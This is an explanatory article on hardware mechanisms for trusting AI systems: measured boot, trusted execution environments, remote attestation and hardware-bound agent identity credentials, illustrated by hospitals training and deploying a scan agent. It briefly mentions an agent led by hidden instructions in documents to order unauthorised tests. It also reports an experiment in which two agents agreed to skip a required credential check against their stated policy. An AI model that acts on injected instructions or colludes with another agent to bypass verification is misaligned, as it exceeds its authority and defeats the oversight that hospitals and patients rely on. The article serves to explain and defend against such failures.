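# Hardware mechanisms for trusting AI systems: agent identity, encrypted training and data isolation

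## What a chip can prove, and to whom

Hardware mechanisms for trusting AI systems are chip features that let a person check or limit what a remote machine does with an AI model and its data. Such chips can hold cryptographic keys that software cannot read, record which programs a machine has started, sign a report of that record for someone elsewhere to check, and encrypt memory so that even the machine's administrator cannot read it. Engineers developed most of this for ordinary computing, to protect laptop disks and company data on rented servers. Newer uses for AI include identifying AI agents (models with software that lets them use tools and act over several steps), training models on data that the machine's owner cannot see, and isolating data and agents from the rest of a network.

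Encryption has long covered data in storage and data crossing a network. A processor, however, ordinarily works on unencrypted data, and whoever controls the machine can read that data in memory. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, says in *Confidential computing* that this problem has become more important as organisations have moved their processing out of their own data centres and lost direct control of it. The Confidential Computing Consortium (2022), an industry group of hardware vendors, cloud providers and software developers, counts health information among the data that needs protection in memory.

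### A hospital example and seven adversaries

Suppose several hospitals want to train one model on their patients' scans. None owns enough machines, so they rent space in a data centre and hire a software company to write the training program. Later they deploy the model as an agent, which reads a new scan, consults the patient's record and orders further tests.

Before buying any protection, the hospitals need a threat model, which lists the adversaries they want to stop, what those adversaries can do, and what the hospitals assume is safe. Seven adversaries matter here.

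| Adversary | What it could do to the hospitals |
|---|---|
| An outside thief | Breaks in over the network and copies the scans, or the model weights (the numbers learned in training, with which anyone can run the model) |
| The machine's operator | Reads the scans from memory with an administrator's rights, or swaps the agent's software for an altered version |
| Another tenant | Rents capacity on the same hardware and spies on its neighbour from there |
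| A person with physical access | Pulls out memory modules, or attaches a probe to the wires between chips |
| A developer who misstates what runs | Promises a training program that keeps no copies, and supplies one that does |
| The agent itself | Orders tests that nobody authorised, whether through error or because a document contained hidden instructions |
| The chip's maker or supplier | Keeps copies of the chip's keys, or ships a chip with a hidden way in |

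One organisation can hold several of these roles. A cloud company that rents out servers, writes the agent's software and designs its own chips is operator, developer and maker at once, so a guarantee it signs itself gives little protection against the company.

### Keys in silicon and the root of trust

Most of the mechanisms rely on digital signatures. A signer uses a private key to produce signatures, and anyone with the matching public key can check them. If the private key is stored in an ordinary file, an administrator or a thief can copy it and sign as the machine from anywhere. Chip designers therefore put the private key inside the chip and provide no command to read it. Software can only ask the chip for signatures, so a valid signature can be traced to a single chip.

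A stranger still needs evidence that the public key belongs to a real chip and not to a key pair somebody made on a laptop. The maker provides a certificate, a signed statement that the key belongs to one of its products. Security therefore depends partly on the factory. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023), a document from the internet's main standards body, compares two ways of getting the key into the device. The maker can generate the key outside the device and copy it in, but must then guard the generator and the whole path along the production line, because the key exists unencrypted at some point. Alternatively, the device can generate its own key pair and never release the secret key. This reduces the risk, but an attacker who slips a different public key into the certification queue can still get that key certified.

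Any such arrangement depends on a component that nothing else checks, which engineers call the root of trust. It is usually a small area of a chip, and all other checks start from it. Everyone assumes that it behaves correctly. Certificates and laboratory tests can support that assumption but cannot remove it, because misbehaviour at the root would go undetected.

The most familiar example is the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security component with its own memory, separate from the computer it reports on. It may be a chip on the motherboard or a protected function inside the main processor. A TPM stores keys, signs with them, and keeps registers (24 in a typical PC) that record what the computer has loaded. The Trusted Computing Group, an industry body, maintains the specification, and its *TPM 2.0 Library* lists Version 185, of March 2026, as the latest.

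### Measured boot

A computer starts in stages, each of which loads the next. In measured boot, each stage computes a hash of the next stage's code, called the code's measurement, and sends it to a TPM register before handing over control. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns input of any length into a short fixed-length number. Changing one bit of the input changes the number unpredictably, and nobody knows a practical way to construct an input that gives a chosen number.

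Software cannot write a value of its choice into the register. It can only ask the TPM to apply one rule, in which the two bars mean "joined end to end":

new = H(old || measurement)

Take three stages after power-on, with the register at zero.

1. Code in read-only memory measures the bootloader, the small program that finds the operating system. The register becomes r1 = H(0 || m1).
2. The bootloader measures the kernel, the core of the operating system. The register becomes r2 = H(r1 || m2).
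3. The kernel measures the hospitals' training program. The register becomes r3 = H(r2 || m3).

The value r3 now depends on all three pieces of code and on their order. For example, if H is the rule "ten times the old value plus the measurement, keeping the remainder after division by 97", and the measurements of the genuine code are 12, 45 and 30, the register goes from 0 to 12, then 68, then 31. If an intruder installs a false bootloader with measurement 13, the read-only code records the 13 before that bootloader runs. With the same kernel and program, the register then ends at 34, so anyone who expects 31 can see that something changed.

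The false bootloader controls everything that loads after it, so it can send false measurements for the later stages. This works against the toy rule, because a third measurement of 27 instead of 30 brings the register back to 31. Against SHA-256, the intruder would have to find a value that produces one particular result out of 2^256, which is far beyond any computer. The protection depends on that difficulty and on the register returning to its starting value only when the machine restarts. It also depends on the TPM enforcing the rule, and *A Bad Dream* (Han, Shin and colleagues, 2018) describes ways to reset and forge the registers through flaws in power management.

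Real machines have many more stages than three. *PCR Boot Events*, a page in the documentation of the open-source networking project strongSwan, shows the log of one Intel computer running Ubuntu Linux, with 136 entries that went into the registers. A checker repeats the hashing from such a log and confirms that the result equals the signed register values, which takes only arithmetic. To decide whether the 136 pieces of firmware, configuration and software are the right ones, the checker also needs a list of approved measurements, and every update makes part of that list out of date.

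A TPM can also use its registers locally, by locking a secret to a particular set of register values. Disk encryption can protect the disk key this way. If a thief starts a stolen laptop from a USB stick to get around the login screen, the register values will be different and the TPM will not release the key.

None of this hides data from the operator. The data centre can boot the approved software, pass every check, and then have an administrator read the scans out of memory.

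### Trusted execution environments

A trusted execution environment (TEE) closes that gap. It is a part of a processor or machine that the machine's own operating system and administrator cannot read or alter. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022) defines it by three properties: outsiders cannot view the data in use inside it, change that data, or change the code that runs there. The consortium says these outsiders may include the host's operating system, its administrators, the owner of the infrastructure and anyone else with physical access. Confidential computing means running a workload inside a hardware-based TEE whose state a remote party can check. Unlike a TPM, which protects keys but does not run a customer's programs, a TEE protects whatever code and data the customer puts in it.

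The usual technique is memory encryption. A circuit in the processor encrypts data on its way to the memory chips and decrypts it on the way back, using keys that stay in the processor. The processor also enforces access rules that block other software from the protected region.

A confidential virtual machine applies this to a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, and isolates it from the host that runs it. Customers like this because existing programs need little change. In Intel's version, Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), a small module signed by Intel stands between the protected machine and the hypervisor, the host software that manages virtual machines. AMD's version, SEV-SNP, gives each virtual machine its own memory key, held by a separate security processor on the chip, and checks memory assignments so that the hypervisor cannot secretly substitute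 one page for another. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells a third kind, Nitro Enclaves, which lets a customer split off part of a rented virtual machine as an isolated compartment with no storage and no outside network connection of its own. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, part of the research organisation's security guidance, lists products from Intel, AMD and Amazon as off-the-shelf options. Training a large model also requires graphics processors inside the protected boundary, which some recent graphics processors support.

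The products differ in whom the customer must trust. Intel or AMD vouches for the reports from its own chips, so a hospital can rent from a cloud company without taking that company's word. AWS's *Cryptographic attestation* explains that the report for Nitro Enclaves comes from the Nitro Hypervisor, which AWS built, and AWS also rents out the machine. These enclaves guard well against the hospitals' own administrators and against a thief who has taken over the rented machine. A hospital that fears AWS itself must rely on AWS's promise about how it built the system, because no independent party confirms it.

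The trusted computing base is all the hardware, firmware and software that must work correctly for a security guarantee to hold. On an ordinary rented server, it includes the hypervisor, the host's operating system, the device drivers and every administrator with a password. A trusted execution environment (TEE) removes those from the trusted computing base, but the processor, its firmware and everything inside the TEE remain. In a confidential virtual machine, that includes a complete operating system and any bugs it has. An outside thief who exploits one of those bugs gets inside the protected area, where memory encryption no longer protects the data.

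The consortium aims to make the owner's route to the data "not an economically or logically viable attack", but concedes that intelligence services and some academic laboratories weigh cost differently. Its scope includes hostile software on the host, whether from the operator or another tenant, and simple physical attacks, such as removing memory modules while they still hold data, watching the traffic on a bus or plugging a device into a port. It excludes scraping a chip open, probing it with an electron microscope and tampering with the processor during manufacture. It also excludes availability, since the operator can always cut the power. The consortium assumes that no exploitable side channel exists, meaning that no data leaks through timing, power use or other by-products of computing. Researchers have already shown that this assumption is false for certain TEEs.

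### Remote attestation and the release of a key

From outside, a TEE looks the same as an ordinary machine set up to imitate one. Remote attestation lets a distant party tell them apart by having the hardware sign a report of the code and configuration the machine has loaded. In the hospital case, the scans arrive at the data centre encrypted, and a key server on the hospitals' premises holds the key.

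1. The key server sends the TEE a nonce, a fresh random number that it has never used before.
2. Code in the TEE generates a new key pair in protected memory and passes the public half to the attestation hardware, along with the nonce.
3. The hardware puts the TEE's measurements, its own firmware version, the nonce and the public key into a report, and signs the report with the chip's attestation key.
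4. The key server checks the signature and follows the certificate chain: one certificate vouches for the chip's key, another for whoever signed the first, and so on up to a root certificate of the maker that the hospitals stored beforehand. It also checks that the maker has not revoked any of them.
5. The key server compares the nonce with the one it sent, and the measurements and firmware version with the values it expects.
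6. If everything matches, the key server encrypts the data key under the public key from the report and sends it. Only the TEE can open the reply.

Each element prevents a specific attack. Without the nonce, the operator could save a valid report, change the software and then replay the report. Without the public key in the report, the operator could run the expected software in a genuine TEE, forward its report and collect the data key on another machine. Without the comparison in step 5, any program in a genuine TEE would receive the scans.

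The last step is attestation-gated key release, which means handing over a decryption key or credential only after checking a machine's attestation. An attestation report doesn't restrict access by itself, but withholding the key until the machine passes the check does. Birkholz and colleagues give two cases similar to the hospitals'. In one, a healthcare system refuses to send records to a machine not known to be in a good state. In the other, a manufacturer releases the key for decrypting a machine learning model only after the customer's device has passed.

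AWS sells a working version in which its Key Management Service acts as the key server. AWS lists six measurements for an enclave: the whole image file, the kernel, the application, the access role of the parent machine, the parent's ID and the certificate that signed the image. The customer encrypts the data, then writes a policy that ties use of the key to chosen measurements. AWS says the certificate in each report expires after three hours. If somebody starts the enclave in debug mode, which opens it to inspection, the measurements are all zeros and the report cannot be used for attestation.

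AWS notes in its guidance on these conditions that the default policy on a new key gives the owning account full access, including decryption. Until the hospitals narrow that policy, an administrator with ordinary permissions can decrypt the scans without any enclave, and no report will show a problem.

It also matters who checks the evidence. Birkholz and colleagues separate the verifier, which appraises the evidence, from the relying party, which acts on the result. A machine can send its evidence to a verifier once and then show the result to many relying parties, as a traveller shows a passport. Or each relying party can forward the evidence to a verifier of its choice, as an employer runs a background check. Either way, small organisations don't need to keep their own lists of approved firmware. But if the operator runs the verifier, the hospitals still have to trust the operator.

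### Three claims that people run together

Attestation can support, within limits, the claims that a chip is genuine and that particular code was loaded. It provides no evidence that the code behaves well, though descriptions of attestation often fail to distinguish these three claims.

The signature and certificate chain show that a chip is genuine, provided that the maker is honest and nobody has extracted the key. They may not identify the particular machine. Birkholz and colleagues point out that a company would admit only the laptops it owns to its network, not every healthy laptop from the same manufacturer. Similarly, a certificate shows that the hospitals are dealing with a real processor of a certain type, but it need not show that the processor is in the building they rented. The location matters because a person who physically holds a machine can try attacks that nobody else can.

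The measurements prove that certain code was loaded, but not that it is still what the machine is running. A nonce proves that the chip signed the report after the key server requested it. The measurements in the report may still date from the last restart, and the machine's state can change a moment after the signature. Between two checks, an attacker could restart a server into bad software, do the damage and restart it into good software. TPM reports include a count of restarts, which reveals this attack. An intruder who takes over a correctly loaded program while it runs does not show up in the reports, because nothing measures the program again.

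A measurement is also just a number until somebody connects it to source code, and a developer can misstate what runs if nobody else can check that connection. If the software company only supplies an expected value, a match shows that the company's program is running, but not what it does. If the hospitals can read the source, build it themselves and get the same value, the company can no longer substitute another program. The hospitals must still find any code in the source that copies scans.

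Hardware cannot prove that a model behaves well, though some accounts blur this point. *Silicon-Level Sovereignty* (Rajwade, 2026), an article by a Google Cloud architect, describes a report that contains the firmware version, the state of the enclave and a hash of the model weights, and concludes: "You aren't guessing if the model is safe; you are verifying it with math." But the hash shows only that the weights have not changed. Suppose the hospitals' model misses fractures in small children because nearly all the training scans came from adults. Its hash will still match every time. The word "attestation" adds to the confusion, because RAND, in a guide that also covers TEEs, uses it for assurances about a model's performance, fairness and robustness. Those assurances have to come from testing. The hash is useful afterwards because it can show that the model in service is the one that was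 tested.

The gap is widest for the agent, because its actions depend on scans, records and messages that arrive after the measurement. Two agents with identical reports can therefore act quite differently. A TEE also protects the code and data inside it from the outside, but does not restrict what that code does. The hospitals' agent could order a hundred needless tests while running in a confidential virtual machine with valid attestation, and the encryption that keeps the operator from seeing patient data would also keep the operator from seeing what went wrong.

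## Digital identity for AI agents and its binding to hardware

When the hospitals' agent requests a patient's file, the records system must check which agent is asking, whom it acts for and whether that person may see the file. An attestation report can show that a machine loaded the approved program, but it does not contain these facts, and many machines may load the same program for different doctors. An agent identity credential provides this missing information as signed data that names the agent, the party it acts for and often what it may do.

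*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites figures in which only 21.9% of organisations treat AI agents as having identities of their own. Another 45.6% run them on shared API keys, which are fixed secrets that let one program call another, and the rest lend them a person's login. If an agent using a doctor's login orders a needless scan, the log shows that the doctor ordered it. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes this kind of sharing as common and as a source of legal and security trouble, particularly for health information.

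### What the credential identifies

"Agent identity" can refer to at least five different things, and evidence for one of them says little about the others.

| Thing identified | Usual evidence | In the hospital case | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| The machine | A key in a security chip, certified by the maker | One rented server | Which of the programs on the server is asking |
| The running program | A short-lived certificate issued to a process | The process that runs the agent's software | What the process will do next |
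| The model | A hash of the weights | The fracture model, version 3 | Which of its many copies is asking |
| One instance of the agent | An instance number, a key of its own, a hash of its instructions | The copy that is handling one scan this morning | What it has read since it started |
| The person it acts for | A token that records a grant of authority | The radiologist, Dr Osei | Which software is using her authority |

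Otsuka and colleagues make similar distinctions between model, agent, workload (their word for a running program) and delegated identities, and argue that conflating them leads to mismatched solutions. A chip maker's product may identify the machine very reliably and leave the other four rows empty. Move the Needle's *AI agents need identities. Can those identities be anchored in silicon?* (2026) explains that this is because an agent is software, which may move between computers, hand parts of a task to temporary helpers and disappear when the work is done.

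### Software credentials and the copied token

SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is an open standard that gives running programs names that other machines can check, and SPIRE is software that implements it. When the agent's process starts, it requests an identity from a SPIRE service on the same machine. The service looks up facts about the process, such as its software image and the account it runs under, and compares them with entries the hospitals' administrators have registered. If they match, the process receives a certificate or signed token with a name such as spiffe://hospital.example/scan-agent. The credential expires soon and the process fetches a new one, so nobody has to keep a password in a file.

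Otsuka and colleagues consider this the most mature part of agent identity. In an ordinary installation, however, the host's operating system supplies the facts about the process, and a dishonest operator can falsify them.

SPIFFE identifies the program but grants it no permissions. Most systems grant permissions through OAuth 2.0, a standard that lets a person give software limited access without handing over a password. Dr Osei logs in to an authorisation server and approves the request. The server then issues an access token, a signed record of what the holder may do, at which service and until when. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) notes that the Model Context Protocol, a widely used way of connecting agents to tools, relies on OAuth as its main method of authorising agents.

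A token can also distinguish the person from the agent by naming the person as subject and the agent as actor. The audit log then records that the agent ordered the scan on Dr Osei's authority. According to Biometric Update's *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents*, IBM sells a version of this called Agent Identity and pairs it with HashiCorp Vault, which issues short-lived credentials. Nvidia's Sentry, a reference design that enforces an agent's limits from a separate processor, also checks identity and delegated authority.

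None of this prevents a thief from using a stolen token if it is a bearer token, which works for anyone who holds it. NIST points out that agents carry such tokens across networks and tools, and that people leave them unencrypted in configuration files and logs. A thief who copies one can send requests from any computer, and the records system will treat them as the agent's. The log will list Dr Osei as subject and her agent as actor for every file the thief reads. Giving the token a short lifetime and a narrow scope limits how long the thief can use it and what they can access, but the records system still can't tell the thief from the agent. On 15 September, NIST (2026) published final guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse.

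### Binding the credential to a key in hardware

The remedy is to make the token useless without a private key that the thief cannot copy, and to use hardware attestation to show where that key is held. With a TEE, the procedure is as follows.

1. The agent's software generates a key pair inside the TEE and obtains an attestation report that ties the public key to the measured code, as it would to receive the key to the scans.
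2. The credential issuer checks the report. If it passes, the issuer signs a credential that contains the agent's name, its permissions and a hash of the public key.
3. For each request, the agent signs a short proof with the private key and sends it along with the credential and the public key.
4. The records system checks the issuer's signature on the credential, confirms that the public key matches the hash, and uses that key to check the proof.

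Engineers call the last two steps proof of possession. The records system doesn't need to check processor certificates or lists of approved firmware, because the issuer has already done so. But it must trust the issuer, and anyone who steals the issuer's signing key can forge a credential for any agent.

The proof must also resist copying. In one common scheme, Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), each proof covers the address and type of the request, the time and a unique number. *Agent Identity Registry System* (Drake, 2026), a proposal for a worldwide register of agents, adds the exact query, the body of the message and selected headers. Under these rules, a thief who captures a complete request cannot replay it or redirect it to another patient's file. Drake also warns that a service that skips the check loses the benefit of the hardware at the moment of use. A records system that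 does so will accept a stolen token, however strong the issuer's attestation is.

A TPM can hold the private key instead, but this gives weaker protection. A thief still cannot use the token elsewhere. However, the TPM signs for software on the host, so an administrator or an intruder with enough rights there can request a signature. Drake lists malware that does this among the attacks the scheme does not stop, and recommends separate protection for the host. If a TEE holds the key, the operator cannot obtain signatures this way, although an intruder who takes over the agent's own program can still sign with it.

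### Fingerprints from the factory

The security of a chip's key depends on how the chip gets it. A physical unclonable function (PUF) derives the key from random manufacturing differences. Two chips of the same design always differ slightly, because one conducting path is a fraction wider or one transistor switches a little later. A simple PUF sends two electrical signals along identically designed paths and outputs 1 or 0 depending on which arrives first. Several hundred of these comparisons produce a bit pattern that nobody chose and that even the factory would struggle to reproduce. The chip can repeat the comparisons whenever it needs its key, so a thief who opens the chip while it is off finds no stored key.

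A race between two nearly equal paths does not always have the same result. If each of 256 bits came out wrong 5% of the time, the chip would reproduce its full pattern about once in 500,000 attempts (0.95^256). A single wrong bit makes the key unusable, so a genuine chip could fail an identity check. Designers therefore add error correction, with enough margin for ageing and changes in temperature and voltage.

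The Dutch start-up Fortaegis has raised $50 million to build a security architecture on such fingerprints and plans to begin commercial manufacturing in 2027. It will have to compete with processors and security modules that already protect keys in other ways. A PUF may make a chip's key harder to steal, but the key still identifies only the machine.

### One attested identity for several agents

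Giving every agent its own confidential virtual machine is slow. In *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud*, Bodea, Misono and colleagues (2025) measured a start-up time of about 18 seconds for one machine and cite a limit of roughly 500 such machines per server for AMD's technology. When they simulated 10,000 agents handling a million prompts, with one machine per agent, the slowest 1% of scheduling delays exceeded 38 seconds, more than twenty times the figure for ordinary software containers.

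The research prototype Omega runs many agents in a single confidential virtual machine, using an AMD processor and an Nvidia H100 graphics processor. AMD's hardware lets software inside the virtual machine run at different privilege levels. A small monitor runs at the highest level. Omega's core, the Trusted Agent Platform, shares the next level with the software that manages the agents, and the agents run at the lowest. An agent that an attacker has taken over therefore cannot read the monitor's memory or change its measurements. The agents have separate memory and no direct network access, so every message to a tool or another agent passes through the platform, which checks it against a policy.

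An agent's behaviour depends on its code, model, prompt and any adapters (small sets of extra weights that tune the model for a task), and different companies may supply these parts. Omega attests them together in two stages. In the first, which happens only once, the user checks an attestation report for the platform, which includes a hash of the graphics processor's own report, and sets up an encrypted channel. In the second, which happens for each request, the platform measures the input, the user's policy and the result. It combines these with stored measurements of the agent code, the model, the adapters and the agents' policy, and returns a report with the answer. Bodea and colleagues call this differential attestation because the platform measures only what is new.

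Suppose the hospitals split their agent into two, one that reads scans and one that fetches records. A single report could cover both, and it would not match the expected values if somebody had replaced the record-fetching agent's adapter. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey of confidential computing for agents, stresses that such evidence is only as useful as the recipient's ability to interpret it.

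Sharing one machine also concentrates risk, because all the agents depend on the same monitor and managing software, and a flaw there could expose them all. Bodea and colleagues exclude physical and side-channel attacks from their threat model and assume that a component that has passed the check behaves according to its measurement.

### A credential for the hospital agent

The table below shows an invented credential for one scan.

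| Field | Value | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | identity.hospital.example | The hospitals' credential server, which signs the whole record |
| Subject | dr-osei | The person the agent acts for |
| Actor | spiffe://hospital.example/scan-agent/0417 | This instance of the agent |
| Audience | records.hospital.example | The only system that should accept the credential |
| Scope | Read scan 88213 and that patient's record; order up to two further scans | The limits of the agent's authority |
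| Validity | 09:00 to 09:10 | The lifetime of the credential |
| Confirmation key | Hash of the public key made in the TEE | The link to the hardware |
| Program | Hash of the approved agent software | Taken from the attestation report |
| Model | Hash of the fracture model's weights | Taken from the attestation report |
| Instructions | Hash of the system prompt, the standing instructions given at the start | Taken from the attestation report |

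OAuth and its extensions define the first seven fields. The three hashes are additions for this example, and the records system would need its own rules for using them.

Suppose a thief copies the credential from a log at 09:04. The thief's request fails because it also needs a signature from a key that exists only inside the TEE. With a bearer token, the thief could have used the credential anywhere for the next six minutes. Cancelling credentials is less reliable. If the hospitals learn at 09:05 that the server is unsafe and remove it from their list, a credential already issued still passes the ordinary checks until 09:10. To close that gap, the records system would have to check every request with the issuer, or the issuer would have to grant even shorter lifetimes.

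Cloning is harder to handle. Otsuka and colleagues observe that anyone with an agent's weights can run many copies of it, and that nobody can enforce uniqueness without binding the agent to hardware. Suppose an insider copies the agent's software, weights and prompt to another server. If that server has no TEE, the clone cannot produce a report, so it gets no credential. If the server has a genuine TEE, the clone's measurements match the original's, so it can generate its own key and pass. The hardware binding stops the clone from using the original's key, but the issuer can refuse the clone its own credential only by keeping a list of the machines that may run the agent and counting the instances it has approved. The hospitals have to decide how many instances to allow.

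Next, the agent passes part of its work to a sub-agent, which compares the new scan with older ones. Under the usual rule for delegation, each step may narrow the permissions but never widen them. The sub-agent should receive its own credential, with its own key, that lets it read the scans but not order tests. Its actor record should show both agents, with Dr Osei still as the subject. OAuth handles one such step well. NHIMG's *NIST AI agent identity standards are redefining enterprise governance* explains that when agent A delegates to B and B calls C, the record of who authorised what can become fragmented. Otsuka and colleagues found no deployed standard for checking a whole chain.

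Checking that each credential grants no more than its parent does not limit the total quantity. If an agent may order two scans and permits three sub-agents to order two each, every credential passes the check, but together the sub-agents can order six. The ordering system therefore has to keep a single count of all scans ordered under the original grant.

Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026) conclude in *Who Governs the Machine?* that ordinary deterministic software outside the language model must make agents check each other's credentials, so that the agents can't decide for themselves whether to do it. They describe an experiment by Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues in which two agents were supposed to authenticate each other. In one run, the agents agreed that one of them would not check the other's credentials, which violated their stated policy. The experimenters thought this happened because the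 language model treated the policy as negotiable.

If somebody edits the system prompt before the agent starts, its hash no longer matches and the issuer can refuse to issue a credential. The hash does not cover what the agent reads later, including documents with hidden instructions, and the credential stays valid even if the agent's plans change. Memory kept between sessions needs separate protection. Omega encrypts each memory entry and adds a number from a protected counter, so that it can detect when an operator restores an older copy. This guards against outside tampering but does not detect false conclusions that the agent itself wrote into memory.

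Finally, the agent's program may run in the TEE but send its questions to a model on another company's servers. The hospitals can then measure the program and the address it calls, but they cannot hash the model's weights. The model field can therefore record only the supplier's claim about which model it runs, and the supplier may change the model without changing its name. Test questions are of limited help in detecting a change, because the same weights can give different answers to the same input. The supplier could run the model in its own TEE and provide a report with a hash of the weights, without revealing the weights. The agent's program could check this report before sending any patient data. Omega avoids the problem by running the model on the same attested platform as the agents, which works only if the model's owner agrees to supply the model.

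### Why people ask for capability attestation

After a records system has verified all ten fields, its operator may still want to know whether the agent is fit for the task. Kurtz and Krawiecka use the term capability attestation for evidence of what an agent has authority to do, which tools it can call, which kinds of data it can reach and what rules constrain it. They describe one proposal to write these attributes into signed credentials and another for a directory for looking up an agent's verified capabilities. The directory is an architectural idea that nobody has yet deployed as a standard.

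The word "capability" covers permissions, tools and skill, and each needs different evidence. The issuer decides the permissions, so its signature is enough. Hardware can measure the tools if the agent loads a fixed set at startup and cannot add more, an approach Kurtz and Krawiecka propose as a speculative extension. The hardware's report would then show that the agent has these tools, unaltered, and no others. They also describe a "composition problem", in which tools that are harmless separately become dangerous together. For example, an agent with one tool that reads patient records and another that sends email can send the records to outsiders.

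A code hash does not establish how skilled an agent is. For a fixed program whose every step follows from its input, such as one that adds up invoices, a hash is enough to establish behaviour, because anyone can examine the program and use the hash to confirm that the same program is running. Kurtz and Krawiecka point out that an agent does not meet this condition, because its steps emerge from a model's reasoning as it runs. Even with a complete copy of the weights, the hospitals could not tell by inspecting them whether the model can spot a hairline fracture in a toddler.

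Hardware can contribute indirectly by certifying the result of a test. A TEE loads the model and a set of scans with known diagnoses, runs the test and signs a statement containing the score, say, 94%, and the hashes of the model and the data. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) cites research systems that produce such statements for performance, fairness and safety. The statement prevents the developer from inventing the score or substituting a different model. It doesn't guarantee that the test is a good one, so a buyer still needs to know who chose the data.

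*Attestation is All You Need* (2026) describes AEGIS, a system for agents on shared scientific computers. AEGIS attests whether an agent's observed actions fit the limits of its authorised job, and also looks for patterns across agents that share the cluster. This comes closer to what people want from capability attestation, but it is evidence only of past conduct. The hospitals could learn that the agent had stayed within its job so far, but not whether it would continue to do so.

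### Work on standards

No finished standard covers everything from the chip's key to the delegated permission. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which published the remote attestation architecture, has a working group, WIMSE, on identities for running software. AIMS, an individual submission to the group, is a proposal for agents. NHIMG's *AIMS and agent identity* describes it as a reference model that combines an issued identity, proof that the agent is in an expected state, a short-lived credential and a check of permissions at run time. When Otsuka and colleagues reviewed the draft in April 2026, its security sections were still unwritten. Transaction Tokens, another specification in development, would carry the authorisation along a chain of calls so that permissions stay narrow at each step.

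NIST began a project on agent identity in February 2026 with a concept paper by Booth and colleagues. They ask whether agent identities should be tied to specific hardware and how to enforce this, but do not propose an answer. They limit the first phase to agents inside organisations and leave out external agents from untrusted sources. A hospital could therefore use the results for its own scan agent, but would get little help with a request from a patient's personal AI assistant.

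The paper drew more than 600 responses. On 27 October NIST followed with ten principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, the principles call for each agent to have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, with minimal, temporary and revocable access and a log that the agent cannot alter. NIST concedes that current standards and technology do not fully meet all of them. It plans laboratory demonstrations and then a practice guide with example systems.

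### A register of agents

Drake's proposal covers the open internet, which NIST's first phase leaves out. Its main target is the Sybil attack, in which one person creates thousands of false identities to send spam or inflate a reputation. Software keys cost nothing to make, but if every identity needs its own physical chip, an attacker needs 10,000 chips to create 10,000 false agents. At an assumed $30 each, the chips would cost $300,000, which would deter most spammers but not a government.

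Enrolment with a TPM depends on the endorsement key, which is unique to the chip and which the maker certifies.

1. The agent's machine sends a registrar the endorsement certificate and the public half of a new signing key.
2. The registrar checks the certificate, computes a hash of the endorsement public key as the chip's fingerprint, and confirms that no other agent has enrolled with it.
3. The registrar encrypts a secret so that only that chip can open it, and only if the new signing key is in the same chip.
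4. The machine returns the decrypted secret, which proves that the certificate and the signing key belong together.
5. The registrar creates a permanent identifier, such as urn:aid:com.1id:id-3387412508, and issues credentials.

Without steps 3 and 4, a cheat could combine the certificate of a real chip with a signing key made in software.

Agents with a physical TPM get the highest of five trust tiers, followed by those with smart cards or USB security keys. Agents with secure enclaves or virtual TPMs rank as medium, and those with only a software key come last. Drake says that a tier is a starting signal and that a lowest-tier agent with years of good conduct may deserve more trust than a new agent in the highest tier.

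Within one namespace, a chip may support only one identity. This suits a robot with its own computer but would be difficult in a data centre, where many agents can share a server. If the hospitals ran 200 agents on one server, the agents would have to share a single top-tier identity or use virtual TPMs, which rank lower because the software that controls the virtual machines can create any number of them. The rule works against Omega's approach, which saves money by running many agents on one machine.

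The register is still a proposal. Version 03 of the draft, from May 2026, is an individual submission with experimental status and expires on 24 November 2026. The shared worldwide namespace cannot open until someone sets up an authority to govern it, so for now organisations could only issue identities under their own domain names. Drake's stated affiliation is 1id.com, which the draft also uses as an example issuer and which would presumably benefit if others adopted the scheme.

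### Privacy and persistent identities

Drake states that the design "deliberately privileges identifiability over pseudonymity" for autonomous agents. Drake argues that people need pseudonyms to protect their dignity and free expression, and that machines have no such interests. A permanent identifier lets others collect evidence about an agent and stops its operator from escaping a bad record by starting again under a new name.

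The argument works for a spam bot or a delivery robot. It is much weaker for a personal assistant because, although the agent itself has no privacy to lose, a record of its activity is also a record of its owner's. Suppose a patient's assistant asks a clinic about an HIV test on Monday and asks an insurer for a quote on Thursday. If both see the same permanent identifier, they can link the requests by comparing records, without learning from the register who owns the agent.

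One reply is to give the agent a different identifier at each service, as some login systems already do for people. The TPM specification also supports direct anonymous attestation, which lets a chip prove it is genuine without revealing which chip it is, and can let it keep a stable pseudonym at a single service. The clinic could then still block an agent that misbehaves there, but it could not find out that the same agent had defrauded three pharmacies. The main purpose of Drake's register is to let services share an agent's reputation in this way. For personal assistants, the patient's privacy seems more important than shared reputation, at least until somebody shows that blocking agents service by service does not work.

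A register could also let its operators track agents. Drake tries to prevent this by barring registrars from recording which services an agent visits and requiring them to delete their logs of issued tokens within 24 hours, but no technical mechanism stops a dishonest registrar from keeping the logs. The draft also weakens this protection by letting a service query the issuer at each request for fresh evidence about an agent's hardware. Each query reveals to the issuer which service the agent is using and when.

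Permanent identities also cause problems. In Drake's scheme, nobody can revoke an identity, and a chip stays tied to its first identity in a namespace even after that identity goes out of use. This stops cheats from escaping a bad reputation by enrolling the same chip under a new identity. But it also stops a clinic that buys a used server from enrolling it under a new identity in that namespace, and a mistaken abuse report may follow a chip for as long as it works. Owners can disable a device and move an identity to new hardware, which helps the original owner but not the buyer.

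Kurtz and Krawiecka discuss zero-knowledge proofs, with which an agent could show that it meets a rule without disclosing the underlying evidence. For example, it could prove that its developer trained it only on data from a permitted country. They regard this as a research direction, because training systems would have to produce verifiable records from the start and no current large-scale system does.

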